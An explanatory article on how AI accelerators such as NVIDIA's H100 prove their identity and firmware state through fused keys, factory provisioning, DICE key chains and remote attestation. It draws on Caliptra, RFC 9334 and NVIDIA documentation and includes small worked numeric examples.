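# Hardware identity keys and remote attestation for AI accelerators

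## What does it take for a chip to prove what it is?

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of what hardware it is and what software it runs. PCs have supported versions of this for about two decades, but it is much newer on AI accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The evidence depends on a device identity key, a secret number that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and that should never leave the chip. NVIDIA burns this key into eFuses, on-chip elements that each permanently store a bit. The chip signs statements about itself with this key or with a second key certified with it. The user checks the signatures before sending the machine anything valuable, such as prompts, training data or model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does).

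### A GPU at the other end of a network

Suppose a company rents an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from a cloud provider. The company sees only a network connection to a server. The server runs an operating system and a hypervisor (the program that divides one server into several virtual machines), and administrators can change both. The server, this software and the administrators together make up the host. When the company's software queries which GPU the server contains, both the query and the response pass through the host.

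A server's host software can easily misidentify its GPU. Every device on PCIe, the bus that connects a GPU to the processor, reports a vendor number and a model number, and a hypervisor can present a virtual device that reports NVIDIA's. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting work on accelerators, lists an attack in which the adversary routes the victim's task to an unexpected or emulated device and watches it run. A speed test would expose a slow emulator, but not a host that keeps a real H100 behind the virtual device and copies all the data passing through. The company needs an answer containing something the host cannot compute, however much of the server's software it controls.

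### Keys, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 384 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share an output. The hash of a firmware file therefore works as its fingerprint. A chip's record of the hash of its own firmware or configuration is called a measurement.

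A key pair consists of two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key and publishes the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't use that key to make a signature. A certificate is a signed statement about somebody else's key. Here, the manufacturer uses its own private key to sign a statement that a given public key belongs to an H100 it made. A user who knows the manufacturer's public key can then recognise a chip without earlier contact with it. A nonce is a fresh random number that the user includes in the question so that an old answer can't be reused.

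An example with small numbers shows how these fit together. The chip's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. To sign a value h, the chip computes s = h⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing h⁷ by 33. To check the signature, the user computes s³ mod 33 and compares the result with h. Instead of a real hash, the example uses h = (nonce + firmware measurement) mod 33. The user expects a measurement of 12.

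1. The user sends the nonce 41.
2. The chip computes h = (41 + 12) mod 33 = 20 and signs it: 20⁷ mod 33 = 26. It returns the measurement 12, the signature 26 and its certificate, which contains the public key (33, 3).
3. The user checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, computes 26³ mod 33 = 20, and finds that this equals (41 + 12) mod 33.

The next day, the host replaces the GPU with a program that has recorded the whole exchange. The user sends the nonce 58, so the value to sign is now (58 + 12) mod 33 = 4. If the program replays the recorded signature, 26, the user gets 20 instead of 4 and rejects it. The correct signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and computing it takes the private key, 7, which isn't in the recording. The program could sign with its own key pair, but the manufacturer hasn't certified that key. It could also present the real chip's certificate, which isn't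 secret, but the certificate contains only the public key.

With numbers this small, the impostor can factor 33 and derive the 7, or try every possible signature against the public key until one fits. Real keys are far too large for either. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key, which has roughly 10¹¹⁵ possible private keys. The arithmetic differs from the RSA scheme above, but the private half still signs and the public half still verifies. The nonce in NVIDIA's procedure has at least 128 random bits and so more than 10³⁸ possible values, too many for a host to record the answers in advance.

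Two gaps remain even when the cryptography is sound. First, an impostor may forward the nonce to a real chip elsewhere and pass back its signature. Second, the nonce shows that the chip signed after the user asked, but the signed values may be much older than the signature, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). A chip may measure its firmware at boot, store the result, and sign it weeks later. RFC 9334 is the general description of remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards.

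### Genuine, identified, and in a known state

When a signature checks out, it is tempting to conclude that "the GPU is trustworthy". That runs together three claims which need different evidence.

One claim a chip may need to prove is that it is a genuine H100. A manufacturer's certificate on the signing key is enough for this, and the user doesn't need to know which H100 it is. Some schemes deliberately hide which device it is. Birkholz and colleagues mention direct anonymous attestation, in which a device proves only that it belongs to a large set of devices.

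Another claim is that this is one particular chip, such as the one an auditor inspected last month. To check this, the user must compare the chip's public key with a list of known keys. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that admits to its network only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. This is partly because someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways a remote intruder cannot, so an owner may trust a machine on its own premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. A certificate of genuineness does not show whether an H100 is in a locked hall or on an attacker's workbench.

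The claim about state is that the chip is running known firmware in a known configuration. A genuine, correctly identified H100 may have its confidential-computing protections switched off, as they are in its standard mode, which lets the host's administrators read its memory, or it may run old firmware with a known flaw. The H100 starts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, but the user must check the measurements to learn which version is running and with what settings. To do that, the user needs reference values, which are the measurements a correct device should report.

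The claim about state depends on the claim of genuineness, since a program imitating a GPU can also report the correct hashes. The measurements are trustworthy only if a part of the chip that the user already trusts took and signed them. That part, called the root of trust, cannot prove its own trustworthiness. Birkholz and colleagues use the term mostly for components that an outside party has to vouch for because no evidence is generated about them.

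### Who vouches, who checks and who acts

RFC 9334 names the parties in such an exchange by role, so one company or program can fill several roles.

| Role | What it does | With a rented NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence (here, the attestation report) | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches, usually by a certificate, that the attester can measure and sign properly | NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements to expect | NVIDIA |
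| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the endorsements, the reference values and a policy, and issues a result | A program in the user's virtual machine, or a service that NVIDIA runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | For example, a server that holds the key to an encrypted model |

The verifier and the relying party are separate roles because they make different decisions. The verifier decides whether the evidence is valid and the state acceptable. The relying party decides how to act on that result, and may refuse a chip that passed every check because it is not on the company's own list. Separating the roles also saves work. Evidence differs from one manufacturer to the next, but a verifier can issue results in a common format under its own signature. A relying party then has to trust one verifier's key instead of keeping up with every manufacturer's formats and certificates.

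Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for attestation results to reach a relying party. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier to check. In one of their use cases, which is close to the AI setting, a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted machine-learning model, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The attacker in this case may be the customer who bought the device.

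In the right-hand column of the table, NVIDIA vouches for the hardware, publishes the expected measurements and, if the user wishes, does the checking as well. RFC 9334 allows this, but a user who lets NVIDIA do the checking has to trust the same company at every step.

### What the proof is meant to protect against

A chip can prove that it is a genuine H100 and still leave its memory open to the host. Anyone sending it secret data therefore also needs proof that the data will go into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host should be unable to read or change.

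*Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), a glossary from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing on it in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The definition includes attestation because a user could not otherwise tell a real TEE from an imitation. The Consortium lists three attributes of a TEE: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. The list omits code confidentiality because the processor needs the workload unencrypted to start it, as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). A user with secret code can start a small public program inside the TEE and have it fetch the rest from encrypted storage.

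On cloud processors, the usual form of TEE is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key unique to that VM. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction of how NVIDIA's largely undocumented system works, explains why this protection does not automatically extend to a GPU. A confidential VM can treat a disk or network card as hostile and send it only encrypted data, because those devices merely store or carry the data. A GPU has to compute on the data, so the data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The GPU therefore has to be inside the trusted area, and the confidential VM should verify what the GPU is before admitting it.

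The same authors set out the threat model, the list of what an attacker may do while the protection still has to hold. It gives the host almost everything:

- The attacker may control the server's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and may read the server's memory.
- The attacker may watch and alter traffic on the PCIe link between processor and GPU.
- The attacker may reach the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that data centres use for remote administration.
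- The attacker may load other firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot.

Denial of service is out of scope because the host controls the power supply and can always switch the machine off, which no signature can prevent. Attacks that open the chip package to probe the wiring inside or the memory stacked next to the processor die are also out of scope. Gu and colleagues describe these attacks as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

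NVIDIA makes a similar but less precise distinction. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. It gives interposers as an example of the basic kind. These are devices that sit on a connection such as PCIe or the server's memory bus and record the data that passes. The protection NVIDIA promises users therefore depends on which attacks count as sophisticated, and that can change as equipment gets cheaper.

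The threat model also assumes that the confidential VM is secure, so a user of a confidential GPU has to trust at least two chip makers. The VM holds the user's data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite several published flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VM technology.

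### From security chips to confidential GPUs

The idea reached ordinary computers in the early 2000s with the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores and signs measurements but, as Birkholz and colleagues note, relies on other components to supply them. Protected areas inside the main processor, known as trusted execution environments (TEEs), followed, among them Arm's TrustZone in 2004. The survey by Wang and colleagues dates formal research on TEEs for accelerators only to 2018, when the research design Graviton proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. Its designers could not alter NVIDIA's proprietary chips, so they evaluated it by emulation. In 2019, HIX instead changed the connection between processor and GPU, but according to Gu and colleagues it left PCIe and the GPU's memory open to hardware attacks. Only a manufacturer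 could put the necessary parts into a commercial GPU, and NVIDIA had been adding some of them for several generations. Nertney lists authenticated firmware in the V100, encrypted firmware in the T4, and a separate microcontroller to check the firmware in the Ampere generation. The H100 became the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. NVIDIA opened the feature for early access in July 2023, advising users to run only representative data and code, released it generally in February 2024, and has since extended it to the Blackwell generation.

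## How does a secret get into the chip, and who else knows it?

A new H100 arrives at a data centre with its private identity key already inside. The process that prints circuits onto silicon makes every chip of a model alike, so the manufacturer has to give each chip its own key afterwards. Anyone who keeps a copy of that key can sign as that chip from an ordinary laptop, and the signatures will pass the user's checks.

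### Fuses and antifuses

An eFuse is a thin strip of metal or silicon that designers make weaker than the wiring around it. To program the bit, a circuit sends a strong enough current through the strip to push its atoms out of place, which breaks the strip or sharply raises its resistance. Reading the bit takes only a small current, which flows easily through an intact strip and hardly at all through a blown one. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer between two conductors. Programming it with a high voltage punctures the layer and leaves a permanent conducting path. Both are called one-time programmable memory.

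An identity has to survive power cuts, resets, new firmware and resale. Data in flash memory would survive these, but software can rewrite it, so an attacker with enough access could give one chip another chip's identity. Fuses can change in only one direction, from intact to blown. If a blown fuse counts as 1, a chip that holds 1010 can later hold 1110 or 1111, but never 0101.

Fuse memory is less fixed than "one-time programmable" suggests, because the unblown bits can still change. In an advisory on its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA describes blowing fuses during diagnostics to permanently disable faulty memory channels, which also changes the measurements those GPUs report. A manufacturer can destroy a fused secret by blowing all the remaining fuses. An attacker could do the same, but would be very unlikely to turn one identity into another. Richardson (2025) writes in *A Taxonomy of operational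 security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that blowing a fuse on some devices takes a voltage that is not normally present, and that tampering with a public key stored in fuses would likely leave the device unable to boot.

### Closing the secret off from software

Chips also keep ordinary facts in fuses, such as serial numbers and calibration data, and software can read those, so a secret needs a separate path. The case with the fullest public documentation is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that a company can build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, publishes the specification, now in version 2.0, with contributions from engineers at AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

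Caliptra's fuses hold a scrambled 512-bit seed, from which the chip computes its unique device secret. The specification bars all updatable code on the chip from reading the fuses that hold the seed. Products that seek certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, must also use a fixed circuit to copy the seed from the fuses into Caliptra, so that even the larger chip's permanent boot code doesn't handle it.

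A decryption engine then decrypts the seed with a second value, the obfuscation key, and places the result in a key vault. Caliptra's boot code can tell the hardware to derive one key from another inside the vault, or to sign with a key stored there, but it refers to keys only by slot number and never reads them. Afterwards the hardware erases its working copies of the seed and the obfuscation key and does not load them again until the next full power-up.

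OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust design, takes a similar approach. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the hardware hides the root key from software once the factory finishes setting up the chip, and only a dedicated key manager can use it. The key manager also mixes in a constant built into the chip's logic gates, so the contents of the one-time memory alone are not enough to recompute the keys.

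In a 2026 post, NVIDIA likewise claims that its Blackwell GPUs have a private signing key that is fused at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The post does not describe the circuits that keep the key hidden.

### Secrets from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) regenerates a secret when the chip needs it, instead of storing it. A common kind uses ordinary on-chip memory cells. Each cell settles into one of two states when the power comes on, and tiny random differences between its transistors determine which. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer cannot choose the pattern or build a second chip with the same one.

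Some cells settle differently from one power-up to the next, and a key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the manufacturer has the chip compute correction data once. Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the secret bit is 1, which the chip writes out five times as 11111. It compares the two strings, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 01001. Months later the cells start as 10010, with one bit flipped. Comparing this with the stored string in the same way gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, which matches the secret bit. Someone who reads the stored string learns that the cells started as either 10110 or 01001, but not which, so the secret bit stays hidden as long as the cells are not biased toward 0 or 1.

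When a chip with a PUF is switched off, its fuses hold no secret. But the designer has to make the error correction strong enough to handle heat, cold and years of ageing, whereas a fuse keeps its value. A PUF also does not guarantee that nobody else knows the secret. If the factory's test equipment can read the cells before the manufacturer closes the test port, it can record their pattern.

Caliptra can combine the two methods. Its obfuscation key may be a constant shared by every chip of a product or a PUF value unique to each chip, and CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF. The choice matters if a dishonest factory programs the same seed into two chips. Suppose the seed is 1011 and each chip unscrambles it by flipping the bits where its obfuscation key has a 1. With a shared key of 0110, both chips compute the secret 1101 and have the same identity. With PUF keys of 0110 and 0011, one chip computes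 1101 and the other 1000, so their identities differ. If the key is shared, someone who knows a chip's seed also needs only that key, which the chip's designers have, to compute its secret.

### From blank silicon to a certified chip

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory procedure. A tester, the machine that checks finished chips, carries it out through JTAG, a standard test and debug port. Fuses on the chip record its lifecycle state, which determines how much of the chip the port can reach.

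1. The tester unlocks the blank chip for testing, which opens almost everything to the port, and checks that the circuits work. It also programs password-like tokens that later changes of state will require.
2. Using one of these tokens, the tester moves the chip into the manufacturing state. This closes the deepest test access before the chip has any secret to protect.
3. The tester sets a request bit and restarts the chip. The boot code reads 512 random bits from the chip's own generator and sends them to the fuse controller in pieces of 32 or 64 bits. It then has the controller compute a checksum over that part of the fuse memory, which locks it against further programming. The boot code reports only success or failure to the tester.
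4. When the chip next starts, it unscrambles the seed and derives its identity key pair (the next section explains how).
5. The tester asks for a certificate signing request, a message that contains the public key. The chip exports it with an authentication code, a checksum that only a holder of a particular shared key can compute.
6. The tester forwards both to a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that signs with a key it never releases. The module checks the code and signs the certificate.
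7. The tester stores the certificate, or just its signature, outside Caliptra.
8. The tester moves the chip into the production state. The debug port now reaches only the circuit that manages the lifecycle, and since fuses record the state, the chip cannot go back.

The authentication code in step 5 fixes a weakness in the first version of Caliptra. A signing request proves that its sender has the matching private key, but not that the sender is a chip. Someone who controlled the connection between the tester and the HSM could therefore, without touching a fuse, submit their own public key and receive a genuine certificate for it.

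Engineers sometimes have to examine a faulty chip, so the production state lets them reopen the debug port with a signature that matches a public key fused into the chip at the factory. Caliptra erases its working secrets before the port opens, so even an authorized engineer cannot read the identity key through it.

The certificate expires in the last second of the year 9999. The chip cannot replace the underlying key, so the manufacturer has no reason to set an earlier date. Caliptra derives two identity keys, one for today's elliptic-curve signatures and one for ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The signature on the elliptic-curve certificate takes up 96 bytes, and the one on the ML-DSA certificate takes up 4,627 bytes, which would need about 37,000 fuses to store. Neither signature has to be secret, so the chip can fetch both from ordinary storage.

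### The factory's certificate authority

A company with several plants has to sign certificates in each, but keeping a copy of its root key in every plant would be reckless. NVIDIA documents a layered arrangement for its switch trays, which hold a rack's network switches. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority at NVIDIA's headquarters, which certifies a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. The facility's authority signs the device certificates. If one facility's signing key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke that authority and keep its root, but the genuine devices certified there can then no longer prove they are genuine.

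The switch trays keep their identity keys in separate Trusted Platform Modules, so this description does not cover GPU keys. Gu and colleagues found that an authority named Provisioner signs the GPU's device identity certificate, with further NVIDIA certificates above it. The name suggests the same factory role, but they do not say whether each GPU plant has its own Provisioner. On BlueField-3, NVIDIA's network processor, the factory installs the device certificate in write-protected memory, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Customers can also install their own certificate chains in slots on the processor.

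OpenTitan describes the systems around such an authority in more detail. In its scheme, the tester communicates with a local server with an HSM attached, which runs only signed programs. A cloud service authenticates this server before sending it the data it needs to start. Another service keeps a registry of the certificates and records which have been revoked. A thief who copied the registry would learn which chips exist but could not sign as any of them.

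### Could two chips get the same secret by accident?

Suppose a manufacturer makes 10 million chips, each with a random 256-bit seed. There are about 10⁷ × 10⁷ / 2 = 5 × 10¹³ pairs of chips and about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible seeds. The chance that at least two chips share a seed is therefore about 5 × 10¹³ / (1.2 × 10⁷⁷), or 4 in 10⁶⁴, which is small enough to ignore.

The calculation assumes that every bit is random. If a faulty generator produced 256 bits of which only 40 were unpredictable, there would be about 1.1 × 10¹² possible seeds, and the manufacturer should expect about 45 matching pairs among its 10 million chips. An attacker who understood the fault could also derive the public key from each possible seed until one matched a chip's certificate. In Caliptra, the attacker would need the obfuscation key as well.

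The certificate authority sees every public key, so it could look for repeats. But in this example, the expected number of matching pairs among the first 100,000 chips is only about 0.005, so the fault would probably go unnoticed until millions of chips had shipped.

Testing the generator directly finds faults sooner. The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation sets two tests for the noise source. By default, one fails if a wire from the source gives the same bit 41 times in a row, which a fair source would do from a given starting point about once in a trillion tries. The other fails if a sample contains more than 1,536 ones or fewer than 512. These tests catch a generator that is stuck or heavily biased, but one with balanced, predictable output would pass both.

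Caliptra allows the seed to be generated on the chip or outside it. In the second method, which the first version of the design used, an HSM or other external equipment generates the 512 bits and sends them to the fuse controller. One external generator is easier to test thoroughly than millions of small ones inside chips. But the seed then exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and somebody may keep a copy. A list of 10 million 256-bit seeds is 320 megabytes, small enough for a memory stick. If a design relies on the seed alone, anyone with the list could sign as any of those chips, using certificates that the manufacturer had issued.

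### Who could hold a copy?

Richardson distinguishes three origins for a key. A device-generated key is created on the device, and an infrastructure-generated key is created in another system, usually at the factory. For a co-generated key, the chip vendor and the factory share a secret in advance, and a common algorithm derives the key from it. Deleting the list of co-generated keys does not protect them, because anyone who still has the shared secret and the algorithm's other inputs can recompute them.

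Whether a vendor has a reason to keep a copy of a key depends mostly on what the key is for. A phone network authenticates a SIM card using a shared secret, so the network must have a copy. A key that only encrypts data on its own device needs no copy elsewhere. An identity key of the kind described here doesn't need one either, because the manufacturer can issue the certificate from the public half.

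Intel's processors have had fused keys of both sorts for SGX, its older kind of TEE. SGX uses the Root Seal Key to encrypt data that stays on the machine. Intel says it generates this key at random, burns it into the processor's fuses, and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. Intel keeps the other key, the Root Provisioning Key, which SGX uses to prove to Intel that a processor is genuine. According to Safeheron, a digital-asset security company, an HSM at a dedicated Intel facility generates the provisioning keys, and Intel sends them to its production plants and maintains a database of them all. Intel's servers use this database to recognise processors, and a thief who obtained it could pose as any processor in it.

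Outsiders cannot check Intel's promise about the Root Seal Key, because a processor behaves the same whether Intel deleted its key or kept it. Apple makes a similar promise about the encryption key in each iPhone. In a statement quoted in The iPhone Wiki's *UID key*, Apple says that neither it nor its suppliers record the key. In older iPhones, equipment outside the chip supplied the key, so the promise depended on that equipment keeping no copy. Since the S8000 generation of processors, the chip has generated the key itself. Apple says its security processor draws random keys from an on-chip generator based on ring oscillators, circuits whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise. Users still have to trust that Apple built the chip as described, but they no longer have to trust that a factory deleted its records.

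NVIDIA says it retains the public half of each H100's fused identity key to issue the certificate. This is equally consistent with a factory system generating both halves and keeping only the public one, and with the GPU generating its own key and exporting the public half. Neither the H100 post nor the Blackwell post states which method was used, or whether any record of the private key ever existed. The Blackwell post's assurance that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host covers the finished product, but not factory equipment that may have handled the key earlier.

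The Caliptra procedure does not establish what NVIDIA does either. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but CHIPS Alliance lists only cloud chips from Google and Microsoft and server chips from AMD as committed to Caliptra. Even AMD's commitment does not establish how its chips get their seeds, because a Caliptra chip may generate its seed internally or receive it from outside. A user cannot tell which method the manufacturer used from the identity certificate, because none of the required fields record it. The specification also excludes factory security from its scope.

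The statements above do not rule out that copies of NVIDIA's and AMD's identity keys exist, and Intel needs a copy of one of its SGX keys. All three companies may still handle their keys with great care. The strongest reason to think that nobody has a copy of a key is that the chip generated it, using a design that outsiders can inspect.

### A second secret from the owner

Caliptra gives buyers some protection if the seed leaked before delivery. The chip also has fuses for 256 bits of what the specification calls field entropy, in four 64-bit slots that the owner can program. Programming a slot should mix a value from the owner with random bits from the chip. At the next reset, the chip derives a new key, the local identity key, from the seed and the field entropy. The owner records the new public key and from then on accepts only that key from the chip. A thief who copied the seed at the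 factory can still compute the original identity key, but not the local one.

The scheme is weakest when the owner first sets up the chip. The chip signs its new local key with the original identity key, and a thief who has the identity key can sign a forged local key in the same way. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on that signature alone, and to program the fuses where nobody can interfere remotely. The number of slots is also limited, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. Anyone who later copies all the fuse data, for instance while the chip is away for repair, also gets the field entropy.

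The owner of a rented accelerator is the cloud provider, whose host the user does not trust. The provider can use field entropy to protect itself against a leak at the factory, but this protects its customers only if they trust the provider to state correctly which local key belongs to which chip.

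## How does one fixed secret also vouch for the firmware?

A chip's fused secret and identity key stay the same for life, but its firmware may change every few months. A signature from the identity key shows which chip signed, but not what firmware it was running, because a chip with altered firmware has the same key and could use it to sign a false report. To fix this, chip designers make some of the chip's keys depend on the code it runs.

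### Refusing code and recording it

Data-centre accelerators control their firmware at start-up through secure boot and measured boot. In secure boot, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of code and refuses to run it if the check fails. The checks begin in the boot ROM, an unchangeable program built into the chip's circuits. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next piece of code and records the hash before starting it.

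Secure boot accepts every version the manufacturer ever signed, including versions with known flaws, and gives a remote user no evidence of which one is running. Measured boot provides that evidence but does not block any firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs do both. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

A measurement is useful only if later code can't erase it. Chips therefore keep measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To add a measurement m to a register that holds r, the hardware replaces r with H(r, m), the hash of the two joined together. The new value depends on every measurement recorded so far and on their order.

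Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, has 32 such registers of 384 bits each. For each of its two main pieces of firmware, one register holds the current measurement and another accumulates every measurement since the last full power-up. CHIPS Alliance explains the purpose with three firmware versions, A, B and C, where B has a flaw. Caliptra can change firmware without restarting, so a chip that now runs C may have gone straight from A to C or passed through B, where an attacker could have tampered with it. The current measurement is the same in both cases, but the accumulated value is roughly H(H(A), C) in the first and H(H(H(A), B), C) in the second. The user gets the signed register value and a log of the versions, and recomputes the value from the log. If the host deletes B from the log, the recomputed value won't match the signed one.

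All this still relies on trustworthy code to sign the registers. If altered firmware can use the identity key, its author can make it sign any hashes.

### Deriving keys from code

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, closes this gap. The boot ROM computes a new secret from the device secret and a hash of the first firmware. It then locks the device secret away and gives the firmware only the new secret. Each stage does the same for the next:

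secretₙ₊₁ = KDF(secretₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some other data into a new value, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The same inputs always give the same output, so a chip computes the same secrets each time it starts the same firmware, without having to store them.

The chip also generates a key pair from each secret. Before a stage hands over control, it signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and a hash of the next stage's code. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed specification for implementing the method, requires the chip to destroy the private key made from the device secret before the new code starts. It also adds other inputs to the hash, including the configuration, the keys that may authorise firmware, and the mode, such as normal or debug. Switching a chip into debug mode therefore changes its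 keys even if the code stays the same.

This three-stage example uses small numbers. The KDF multiplies the secret by the hash and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret also serves as the private key, and the public key is 5 raised to the power of the private key, mod 23. The device secret is 7, the hash of the loader (the first firmware to run) is 4, and the hash of the main firmware is 3.

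1. The boot ROM has the secret 7. Its public key is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17, which the manufacturer certified at the factory.
2. The ROM hashes the loader and computes 7 × 4 mod 23 = 5. The loader's public key is 5⁵ mod 23 = 20. The ROM signs a certificate stating that key 20 belongs to a loader with hash 4, locks away the 7, and starts the loader with the secret 5.
3. The loader hashes the main firmware and computes 5 × 3 mod 23 = 15. The firmware's public key is 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. The loader signs a certificate stating that key 19 belongs to firmware with hash 3, erases the 5, and starts the firmware with the secret 15.

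Now an attacker changes one byte of the loader, and its hash becomes 18.

| Stage | Original hash | Secret | Public key | New hash | Secret | Public key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | – | 7 | 17 | – | 7 | 17 |
| Loader | 4 | 5 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Main firmware | 3 | 15 | 19 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The old certificates cover keys 20 and 19, and the altered chip can't sign with either. The ROM does issue a certificate for the new key, 22, but this certificate gives the loader's hash as 18, so a user who expects 4 will reject it. The main firmware is unchanged, but its key has changed too because its secret depends on the loader's.

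Unlike a real KDF, the toy one can be reversed. The altered loader has the secret 11 and can compute its own hash, 18, so it could undo the multiplication and recover the 7.

The altered loader can also sign a certificate with a false hash for the main firmware. A user therefore has to check the chain from the manufacturer's end and stop at the first piece of code that looks wrong, since that code may have forged everything after it.

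DICE measures code before it starts, so it doesn't detect an attacker who exploits a bug to take over the approved loader while it is running. This attacker can steal the loader's secret, 5, and sign as the approved loader. But when the manufacturer fixes the bug, the repaired loader has a different hash, so it gets a new secret that the attacker can't compute from 5. A firmware update doesn't help if the attacker steals the device secret itself.

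### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra puts two identity keys at the top of the chain and the firmware keys below them. CHIPS Alliance gives the derivation in its ROM specification:

1. **Initial identity.** The boot ROM runs the unique device secret through a KDF with a fixed label, and generates the initial identity key from the result. This is the key that the manufacturer certified at the factory. The ROM then erases the device secret.
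2. **Local identity.** The ROM mixes in the field entropy, the random value that the owner can add, and generates the local identity key. It signs this key's certificate with the initial identity key and then erases the initial private key.
3. **First firmware key.** The ROM checks the signatures on the first changeable code and extends a register with its measurement. It mixes the register's contents into the secret, generates a key, and signs the certificate with the local identity key.
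4. **Runtime firmware key.** The first firmware mixes in a hash of the runtime firmware, which stays active while the chip is working. It signs the new key's certificate and passes on the new secret, but not its own.

The identity keys don't depend on the firmware, so the manufacturer and the owner can each record a key once and still recognise the chip after an update. The manufacturer doesn't have to certify the new firmware keys, because the chip signs their certificates itself.

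The register in step 3 also covers the chip's lifecycle state, whether the debug port is locked, and the public keys that authorise firmware. Unlocking the debug port changes the firmware keys.

Caliptra is a small part of a larger chip, and the rest of the chip has its own firmware. Before each piece of this firmware starts the next, it deposits the next piece's measurement with Caliptra. Caliptra's runtime firmware then certifies one more key, which signs the user's nonce, and lists the deposited measurements in that key's certificate. The boot ROM can hold only eight measurements before the runtime firmware takes over. If the chip needs to deposit more, CHIPS Alliance requires it to disable attestation until the next full restart, because the report would be incomplete.

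### How the H100 starts

The H100 has several small control processors alongside the cores that do the AI computation. A reply in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, gives their approximate starting order:

1. An external root of trust, a separate chip on some circuit boards, starts first. It controls the flash memory that holds the firmware.
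2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from a boot ROM inside the GPU.
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) starts next. It initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
4. SEC2, a security processor, starts last. It checks and decrypts data that arrives from the confidential VM.

On boards with the external chip, both that chip and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware, so an attacker has to get past two checks.

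The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, the CPU-side software that operates the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the firmware is loaded on the H100's generation and the later Blackwell GPUs. The driver waits for the FSP to finish starting, then sends it a message containing the memory address of a small first program, the program's hash, an RSA signature and the public key for checking that signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts the program, which checks and loads the main GSP firmware.

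Gu and colleagues found that the driver places these files in unprotected memory. The host could alter them there, but the signature check would fail. The FSP must also have its own way to recognise NVIDIA's public key, since an attacker could otherwise supply their own key and a matching signature. The kernel documentation does not explain how the FSP does this.

### The H100's attestation key

The H100 has a fused device identity key, which does not depend on the firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU also derives an attestation key from its fused secret and certain firmware measurements, and uses that key to sign its attestation reports. NVIDIA's factory authority signs the certificate for the device identity key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A user can therefore follow the signatures from NVIDIA to the chip, and then to a key that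 depends on the chip's firmware.

A change to any measurement that goes into the attestation key gives the GPU a different key, but Gu and colleagues do not list these measurements. For all other firmware and settings, the user relies on the attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements to compare with NVIDIA's reference values.

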